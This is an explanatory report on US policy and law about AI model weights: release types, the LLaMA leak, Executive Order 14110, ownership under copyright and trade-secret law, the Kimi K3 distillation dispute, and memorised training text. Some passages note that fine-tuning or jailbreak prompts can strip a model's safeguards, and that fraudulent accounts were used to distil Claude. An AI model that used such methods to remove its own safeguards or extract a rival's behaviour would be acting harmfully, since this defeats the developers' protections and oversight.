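# Ownership and disclosure of AI model weights in US policy

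## What are model weights, and why did governments take an interest in them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have billions or trillions of them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the numbers combine, can run the model. Weights hardly figured in US policy before 2023. Since then, officials and legislators have proposed or adopted rules on who must report holding weights, how developers must guard them, who may inspect them, and whether developers may export or publish them. Who owns the weights remains partly unsettled.

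### How training produces weights

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights, sums the products, and passes the results through more layers of similar arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. With different weights, the same input produces different probabilities. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) likewise defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

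Software sets the values of the weights during training, starting from more or less random numbers. It feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and computes an error score called the loss. The software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. If L is the loss and η a small step size, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens, and the final values are the trained model's weights.

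That is only the first stage, pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), separates it from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Both stages adjust the same numbers, so a model's tendency to refuse to help with a crime is stored in the same file as its knowledge of chemistry.

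Weights are easy to confuse with source code, training data and outputs. Source code is text that people write and can read. The code for a model's architecture is short compared with the weights, and it produces noise without trained weights. The model card (a sort of data sheet) for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, fits the main facts of the architecture, such as its 93 layers, in a short table, while the model has 2.8 trillion weights. Training data is the text and images used to train the model. The weights are a product of that material and do not store it as a library would, although models can reproduce some passages. Outputs are what the model produces when somebody runs it, and a user can collect millions of them without seeing the weights.

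### Kinds of release

A developer can keep a finished model entirely in-house, but more often it sells access. Customers send requests and receive replies through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, while the weights stay with the developer and the cloud companies it picks as hosts. In both cases the model is closed. The developer of a closed model can also limit who uses it. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, as The Next Web described it in July 2026, gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws, while Anthropic keeps the weights.

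Restricted release means giving the weights themselves to approved recipients, typically researchers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download them.

Real releases combine open and closed access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, described a spectrum of options. Developers can open a model in stages, so that problems show up before access widens, or publish a base model and keep the consumer product they build on it closed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), while officials in Washington argued over whether to restrict Chinese models.

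"Open weight" is also a narrower label than "open source", which normally implies freedom to use the software for any purpose. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) gave Moonshot some credit for sticking to "open weight" in its materials, because its licence puts conditions on large commercial hosts.

### Why weights attract rules

The first reason for governments' interest is how much model weights cost to develop. Training a frontier model, one at or near the current limit of capability, is extremely expensive, and the weights contain most of what the developer has paid for. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs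 for the models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models it never released. The price of the final run, the figure people usually quote, therefore understates what a finished model cost to develop, perhaps by a factor of ten in OpenAI's case. Final runs made up a somewhat larger share of spending at two smaller Chinese developers, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, though both estimates are highly uncertain.

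Spending has grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure is for the whole company, not any single model, but it shows the scale of business that depends on a few sets of weights.

Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Kimi K3, whose size is public, has 2.8 trillion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, which makes 5.6 terabytes in total. They can also round the numbers to a coarser scale, a technique called quantisation. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the total falls to 1.4 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. Dividing the total size by the connection speed gives the times below, which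 include a 1-gigabit line, which some households have, for comparison.

| Form of the Kimi K3 weights | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 12.4 hours |
| Four bits per weight | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Actual download | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The last row uses the size that Willison reported on the day of release. Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, so the small file is the model in its intended form rather than a degraded copy. The file is a little over 1.4 terabytes, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. It fits on a two-terabyte drive.

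These times are for a perfect connection with no monitoring. A thief inside a well-run company would face limits on outgoing traffic that don't apply to a public download. But even if the transfer were a hundred times slower, twenty minutes would become about 33 hours, which is still very little time to copy weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

Running the copy is harder. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, because it routes each token through 16 of its 896 sub-networks, or "experts". The next token may use different experts, so a host has to keep all of them available. The version of Moonshot AI's model card on Dell's model hub lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible machine. Most individuals could not run K3 on hardware like that, but a company could without great difficulty. Willison found seven providers already selling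 access to K3 when the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price.

A developer that sells API access to a model can close an account, change the model or switch it off. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that once a developer publishes the weights, it can neither withdraw them nor moderate how people use them. A hosting site may delete the file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file, so there is no central host to shut down. People who run a model on their own machines also send nothing back to the developer. This helps a hospital keep its records confidential, but it also means the developer can't see when someone uses the model for fraud.

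NTIA noted that large or heavily used models mostly run in commercial data centres, a qualification that debates about "irreversible" release tend to omit. The firms that operate these centres are easy to find and likely to respond to legal demands. A takedown demand may therefore do more to reduce use of a model the size of K3 than of one that fits on a laptop, though it would not recover copies already distributed.

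Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights and so its behaviour. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. People use it to adapt a model to a language its developer neglected. It can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, since those are stored in the weights, and whoever does this can then distribute the altered model freely. A developer that serves a closed model can also screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but these protections run on its own servers and are not part of the weights.

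The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users do this with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which researchers have used to strip protections from GPT-4. But with a closed model, the developer has a chance to notice the weakness and fix it for every later user.

Keeping weights secret does not fully protect a model's value, because rivals can copy some of it without the weights. Denain and Wu note that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's outputs, a practice called distillation, which even a rule that perfectly protected weights would not prevent. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude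 in this way.

### From the LLaMA leak to an executive order

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose largest version has 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent. At two bytes per weight, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than two minutes.

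On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers had received the "model weights", how Meta had vetted them, what had been in place to stop further copying, and whether the company had considered offering an API or a sandbox on its own computers instead. These questions were about how Meta released the model, and would have made little sense for an ordinary website or app.

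The senators had little evidence of harm. They mentioned people using LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and otherwise found it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting the model. They also noted that when asked for a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT declined and LLaMA wrote it. That difference probably had more to do with how little Meta had trained LLaMA to refuse requests than with the release of the weights, since a developer can also serve an unguarded model through an API.

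The senators' stronger point was that Meta could not withdraw LLaMA after releasing it. Stanford researchers, by contrast, had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built from LLaMA, when it gave false and troubling answers. The senators did accept that outside researchers with the full model can find and fix weaknesses that closed systems hide, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could entrench those companies.

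Less than five months later, on October 30, 2023, weights appeared in an executive order for the first time. By then the concern had grown well beyond spam to models that might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, mount powerful cyberattacks or evade human oversight. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on such models' weights and to study the open ones, and the study was assigned to NTIA.

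### Ownership, possession and access

The order required companies to report, among other things, "the ownership and possession of the model weights". The drafters were right to distinguish ownership from possession, because arguments about who should "control" weights often conflate who owns them, who has a copy, and who may use or inspect them, and these questions regularly have different answers.

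Owning model weights means having legal rights over them, such as the right to sell them, license them, or sue over a copy. Possessing them means having a copy. A cloud company that hosts a closed model possesses the weights but doesn't own them. Everyone who downloaded LLaMA from BitTorrent possessed its weights, with or without Meta's permission. Access is permission to do something with a model, and it doesn't require having a copy. An API customer uses weights that stay on someone else's computer. An inspector with white-box access may examine or run the weights directly, as well as send prompts, and can do so on the developer's premises, taking away only notes.

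Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company can possess the model's weights without having the right to use them commercially. Anyone can download the weights in an afternoon. But Willison reported that a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve consecutive months.

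Proposals for government control differ in the same ways. A government could hold shares in a developer without receiving a copy of its weights. It could demand a copy for testing while leaving the developer's property rights intact, or send inspectors without taking shares or a copy. An export rule limits whom the owner may give a copy to.

Possession is the hardest of these to restore, and the developer's legal tools for recovering it depend on ownership. Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta for any takedown notices it had sent under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the usual way to get an infringing file removed from a website. Such a notice works only for a copyright holder, and it is far from obvious that anyone holds a copyright in a list of numbers that no person wrote.

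## Who owns a model's weights under present US law?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that Meta sent takedown notices for unofficial copies of LLaMA, then gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that receives a counter-notice normally restores the file within 14 business days unless the claimant sues. To keep LLaMA offline, Meta would have had to persuade a court that it held a copyright in the model's weights, a set of 65 billion numbers.

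No US statute settles who owns weights. Engineers already treat them as property. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of technical defences, puts them under the heading "Model IP". US law has no equivalent category, so a developer has to build a claim from copyright, patent, trade-secret and contract law. The strength of that claim depends mostly on whether the developer has published the weights. A developer has a strong case against someone who steals secret weights, but once the weights are public, it has little beyond its contracts with the people who agreed to them.

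### Copyright

Copyright would suit developers best because it binds everyone who copies a work, including people who have never dealt with the owner, but it requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his own AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court agreed in 2023. The appeals court in Washington affirmed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The appeals court reasoned that the Copyright Act bases a copyright's length on the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, neither of which makes sense for a machine.

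*Thaler* doesn't settle the matter for weights, since no developer would name its training software as the author. The appeals court left open how much a person must contribute to a work made partly by a machine. The Copyright Office had addressed that question in its March 2023 guidance, which requires a person to have had "creative control" over the work. The Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the software determines the rhymes and the words, so the Office would not register the poem.

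Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where staff choose the data and the method but software sets the value of each weight. They argue that staff have, if anything, less direct control over the weights than a user has over the output of a prompt. They also raise an objection that would apply even if a court found a human author. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and a file of weights is close to being a procedure for turning an input into an output.

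A developer might answer that computer programs are functional too, and that courts protect them even as object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs and few people can read. The Third Circuit did so in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). Also, the defendants who won the functionality cases had usually copied one element of a program, such as its interface, while someone who downloads weights copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, which weights are not.

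A developer's best argument for copyright in its weights starts from the choices its staff make. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light, even though the camera recorded the image mechanically. A developer can argue that its staff make similar choices when they decide the mix of data, write sample conversations, choose which answers earn a reward, and compare trial models before settling on one. It can also point to copyright in compilations, which protects a creative selection of material even when the compiler owns none of the items.

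Henderson and Lemley doubt the compilation argument. Many datasets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which developers filter automatically, and taking everything one can scrape is hardly a creative selection. They concede that deliberate, individual filtering decisions might earn the dataset some protection, but they think that protection is unlikely to extend to a model trained on it.

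The photography argument seems stronger for the later stages of training, in which people write and pick examples by hand, than for pretraining. It still has a serious weakness, because Sarony's choices are visible in his picture, while a developer chooses the model's behaviour but not the values of its weights. Training twice on the same data from different random starting values produces two models that behave much alike, though nearly every weight differs. And the behaviour of a machine looks a lot like the function that section 102(b) excludes from copyright.

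No US court appears to have ruled on whether copyright protects model weights. A ruling for developers would matter even if the protection were very thin. Thin copyright in a compilation covers little more than exact copying, but people generally copy weights exactly.

Two other copyright claims offer a developer little protection for its weights. The software that runs a model probably qualifies for copyright, but it is short and interchangeable, and a rival can write its own. A developer could also claim that its weights contain memorised copies of text the developer wrote, but it would then be adopting the argument that authors use against AI companies over their books and articles.

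### Patents

Patents cover inventions such as a training method or a new architecture, not a particular file of numbers. The inventor must be human, and courts reject patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit threw out patents that applied ordinary machine learning to scheduling television broadcasts. A patent holder also has to publish how the invention works, which developers are reluctant to do. A valid patent on a technique binds even people who have never heard of it, so a firm that runs someone else's weights in good faith could infringe, but only if running them uses the patented technique.

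### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law needs no author. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of information can sue in federal court if it meets these conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
- The information relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.
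- The defendant acquired, disclosed or used it without consent, and knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy.

Closed weights fit this description well. The Act's list of examples includes formulas, programs and codes. Secrecy plainly has value, because a rival that obtained a leading model's weights could sell access to the model the next day without having paid for the research. Customers can use the model through an API for years without learning its weights. The "reasonable measures" requirement is the doubtful element because it depends on the developer's conduct. A company that let every engineer copy its weights to a laptop would have trouble meeting that requirement in court.

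A successful owner can get an injunction, damages and, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, additional damages of up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the seizure of the copies before the defendant is told of the suit. But the Act permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a competitor that trains its own model to the same standard is not liable to the first developer.

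Publishing a model's weights ends their trade secret protection, so Moonshot can't claim Kimi K3's weights as a secret, although it can still claim its unpublished training data and methods. Restricted release is harder to classify. A developer that gives weights to fifty researchers who have all promised confidentiality probably still has a trade secret, but it may not if it gives them to several thousand on loose terms.

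A leak can destroy a trade secret just as a voluntary release can, even if the owner did nothing wrong. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an injunction against a man who had reposted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had spread too widely to still be secret by the time the industry group went to court. The court acknowledged that a secret might survive a brief or obscure posting. The case arose under California's statute, but the federal definition of a trade secret is similar.

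Prosecutors and companies have used trade-secret law against people accused of taking AI technology, but the best-known cases do not concern weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he took described Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. In *xAI v. Li*, filed in August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month, with allegations that centred on source code and data-centre operations. In theory the statute fits closed weights well, but its application to them is largely untested.

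*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a Boston firm that specialises in such disputes, describes why theft of AI trade secrets can be hard to prove. In earlier cases, a plaintiff could often see from outside that a defendant was using its secret. Even AI developers can't fully trace why a model produces a given output, so a stolen training technique may leave no visible sign. Theft of weights should be easier to prove than theft of know-how, provided the plaintiff can get access to the defendant's files. An examiner can compare two sets of weights number by number, and light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to the original. Shi and colleagues also describe watermarks and fingerprints that help to show whether one model was derived from another.

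### Licences and terms of use

An open-weight licence lets people use a model's weights under certain conditions. Licensors of ordinary open-source software can enforce such conditions through copyright. If a user breaks one, the permission lapses and the copying becomes infringement, as the Federal Circuit held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The licensor can sue anyone who copied outside the terms, even someone who never agreed to them. If copyright does not protect weights, the licence is only a contract between the developer and the people who accepted it.

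Getting acceptance is easy on an official download page. By 2024, Meta and Stability AI made users click to agree before downloading their models there. But people re-upload open models all the time, sometimes with the licence altered or missing. Consider Kimi K3's rule that large hosts must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. A US cloud company that clicked through the terms has made a promise that Moonshot can try to enforce. One that took the same file from a mirror site with no terms attached has probably promised nothing. (Moonshot would still have practical ways to press a large host, which may want early access to the next model.)

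Even a properly formed contract may fail, because section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts often apply it to material that copyright leaves unprotected, reasoning that Congress left such material free on purpose and a company shouldn't be able to restrict it again through website terms. Federal courts disagree about how far section 301 reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract binds only its parties and so is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. The Second Circuit ruled the other way in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court would not let it use its terms of service to control their reproduction.

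Judges in Northern California, where many developers have their headquarters, have also ruled differently on whether copyright law preempts contract and tort claims. In 2024, Judge William Alsup ruled that the social network X could not use contract and tort law to create a private copyright system over its users' posts. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic for scraping its site, and she sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*. Anthropic had argued that Reddit's claims were in substance copyright claims. If Anthropic ever sued someone for breaking its own terms, the defendant could make the same argument.

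Even the stricter courts are less likely to find a contract preempted if it includes a promise to pay, so a paid contract for API access is more likely to survive a preemption challenge than the conditions attached to a free download. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the "responsible use" terms in open licences, which forbid things like fraud or sexual images of real people, are mostly unreliable. They argue that legislators should ban the harmful uses directly. As of 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms.

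### Staff, cloud hosts and customers who fine-tune

Ownership is fairly clear between a developer and its employees. The employer owns any copyright in what employees create as part of their jobs. Inventors own their inventions until they assign them, so technology companies put an assignment in the employment contract. Trade secrets belong to the company, and employees owe it a duty of confidence. An engineer who leaves may take general skill and experience but not the weights. This distinction is important in California, which refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

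The hosting contract usually lets a cloud company only store and run a closed model's weights. Sharing the weights with a host doesn't end their secrecy as long as the host must keep them confidential.

Ownership is harder to determine after fine-tuning, because the customer's data changes the developer's weights. It depends almost entirely on the contract. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, users own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. That clause settles ownership between the user and Meta, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. With a closed model, the customer normally sends examples to the provider, which adjusts the weights on its own machines and sells access to the result. The customer keeps its rights in the examples but never receives the weights.

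The developer's original weights and the changes made by fine-tuning for a customer can sometimes be stored separately. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the original matrix of weights W stays fixed, and fine-tuning produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W′ = W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A contract can easily give the customer the small file and leave the large one with the developer. If fine-tuning alters every weight in place, the parties can't divide the result this way, and a dispute is more likely if their contract doesn't mention ownership.

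### A stolen model in the hands of two companies

Suppose an engineer copies a developer's closed weights without permission and posts them on a file-sharing site. A translation company downloads them, believing they are an ordinary open release. A bank that had already licensed the same model downloads them too. The bank had promised to keep the weights confidential and run them only on agreed machines, but it runs the leaked copy on other machines to avoid a higher fee. Ten days later, the developer writes to both companies.

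The developer has strong claims against the engineer. By posting the file, the engineer misappropriated a trade secret, breached the employment contract, and may well have committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, would fit an outside hacker much better than the engineer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to open a file doesn't break that law by opening it for a bad purpose. Even if the developer wins, an engineer is unlikely to be able to pay for the loss of a frontier model.

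A translation company that downloads leaked weights with no reason to suspect a theft does nothing unlawful under trade-secret law. Once the developer writes to tell it where the weights came from, further use can count as misappropriation, but only if the weights are still secret. If the site hosting the file removed it after a few dozen downloads, the developer has a decent argument that they are. If thousands of people are sharing it, *Bunner* suggests that the developer has probably lost trade-secret protection. The developer therefore has to find and notify downloaders before the file spreads. The rule is different for a stolen car, which an innocent buyer must return however many people have seen it.

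The bank is easier to hold liable because it broke its promises to the developer and can hardly claim that it mistook the file for an open release. Depending on the contract's wording, the developer could still have a contract claim after the weights are no longer secret. Many confidentiality clauses lapse once information becomes public through no fault of the recipient, so the bank's promise about machines may protect the developer more than its promise of secrecy.

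| Claim | Engineer | Translation company | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Yes | Only for use after the letter, and only while the weights remain secret | Yes, while the weights remain secret |
| Contract | Yes | No | Yes, if the licence covers this copy |
| Computer fraud | Doubtful for an insider | No | No |
| Copyright, if weights had any | Yes | Yes, despite its ignorance | Yes, for copying outside the licence |

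The result in the copyright row depends on the authorship question. Copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge, so if a court recognised copyright in weights, the developer would have a claim against the translation company and everyone else who downloaded the file.

### Distillation and the Kimi K3 dispute

Distillation, or training one model on another's replies, avoids most of the legal protections for weights because nobody copies the weights. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that API access is enough to do it. Some projects use both existing weights and distillation. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, started from LLaMA's weights and was trained on the replies of an OpenAI model.

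In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports the company's allegation that they used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax.

The US government took up the accusation on July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). He also suggested that Moonshot had evaded export controls on Nvidia chips (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*). The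 Commerce Department was investigating Chinese firms' use of such chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the spokesperson called the accusations a double standard without evidence or legal backing. The spokesperson also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and pointed out that the US and Chinese models were released very close together.

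Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, 37 days before K3 came out. That is too little time to build a model of K3's size around Fable's replies, but probably enough to add a batch of them late in training. The dates are therefore evidence against the idea that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but they don't help much in determining whether Moonshot used Fable at all.

The ministry's remark about legal backing is partly right. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". But a copyright claim over the model's replies would again face the rule on human authorship, and Anthropic's terms assign whatever rights it has in those replies to users who comply with the terms. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers the attacks, as the labs describe them, "very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim". The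 developer itself sends the replies to the customer, and the weights never leave its servers.

A developer could still argue that distillation through thousands of false accounts is misappropriation, because the trade-secret statute lists misrepresentation among improper means and the false accounts look like misrepresentation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to harvest a huge number of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could get a single quote from the public website. But the bot was reconstructing Compulife's secret database piece by piece, whereas a distiller ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour. A developer might have a stronger claim if the distiller had extracted the model's hidden reasoning, which the developer withholds from customers.

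Breach of contract is the more natural claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that it is hard to prove who was behind a scattered set of accounts and what harm they did. A company that buys a dataset of replies from someone else never agreed to the terms. The preemption cases could also hinder such a claim, and Henderson and Lemley think courts may refuse on competition grounds to enforce a ban on building rivals.

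False identities may support a developer's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LawAI notes that an ordinary breach of terms doesn't generally violate the Act, but getting around access limits might. The claim is stronger against a user who returns under another name after the developer has explicitly banned them. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, treats this as unauthorised access. Under present law, Anthropic's best suit against Moonshot would therefore probably combine breach of contract with computer fraud. Anthropic would still have to link the accounts to Moonshot and collect any judgment from a company based in Beijing.

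Later US measures have mostly bypassed these gaps in private law. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation by China (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). By mid-October, the government had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or cited it as a reason to add any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

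In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models. Starting with a definition is sensible because developers widely train on the output of other models.

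Technical defences may already be doing more than the law to prevent distillation. Zhou reported that Anthropic introduced new ones in October, including limits on editing a conversation's history, which make the model's reasoning harder to extract. In November, people familiar with the Chinese developer Z.ai said that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One of them attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account, and only about Z.ai. Moonshot was reportedly worried about a Commerce Department rule, in force since November 19, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more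 if it lost that computing power entirely.

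## Do authors and data subjects have a claim on weights trained on their material?

People other than developers may have a claim on model weights, because models learn from books, articles, songs and photographs that other people made, and sometimes from personal data that a company had no right to use. Generative AI companies face more than a hundred pending US lawsuits for copyright infringement (Lemley and Cooper 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). Most of these suits challenge the copying that companies do to train a model. Claims on the weights depend more on whether the finished model is itself a copy of works in its training data. If it is, making or downloading the weights can infringe copyright even if the model never outputs any part of those works.

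### Compressed copies or statistical patterns

The argument that weights contain copies starts from the loss, the error score that training reduces. For each token, a language model's loss can be written as −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is also the number of bits needed to send the token to someone who already has the model, which is one bit if P is one half and almost none if P is close to one. Lowering the loss therefore means finding weights that minimize the extra bits someone with the model would need to reconstruct the training text.

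In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) conclude that a model's weights are a compressed version of its training data, and that a prompt is the key that decompresses part of it. They tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence Noam Chomsky devised to be grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each later word a probability above 0.9. Knowledge of English can't explain these probabilities, so the model must have retained the sentence.

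Llama 3 70B can't have retained all of its training text, though. It learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Identifying one token in its vocabulary takes 17 bits, so the training text comes to about 255 trillion bits. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold about 1.1 trillion. No lossless method compresses ordinary text by a factor of 230, so most of the detail must have been lost. Because a model's output usually differs from its training text, Franceschelli and colleagues think the weights are more likely to be a derivative work (an adaptation, such as a translation or a film version) than a plain copy. They write mainly about European law.

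AI companies reply that weights hold only statistical correlations. Lemley and Cooper illustrate this view with Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed to type *Harry Potter*. Nobody would say that the book is in Word, because a user would have to supply the whole text to get it out. Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a work does not prove that it is in the model, because the prompts contribute too much to the result. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper answer that a brain scan needs a separate system to rebuild the picture, whereas the model produces the text itself.

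Both descriptions can be true of the same weights, which may hold general patterns from most books and nearly the whole text of a few. Following the Word comparison, one could tell which description fits a particular book by measuring how much of its text a user has to supply.

### How much of a book can researchers get out?

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) made roughly that measurement for 14 models and 200 books. The 200 came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of them at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

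They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The probability of reproducing a 50-token passage, p, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. At that threshold, someone with the model and the preceding 50 tokens needs only about 10 more bits of information (log₂ 1,000) to specify the passage, compared with 850 bits to write it out from scratch at 17 bits a token.

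To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for its Llama 3.1 models. They tested about 62,000 passages from one novel. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the passage most likely to be reproduced had a probability of around one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. From one Books3 title, it reproduced only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which were probably in its training data from other sources.

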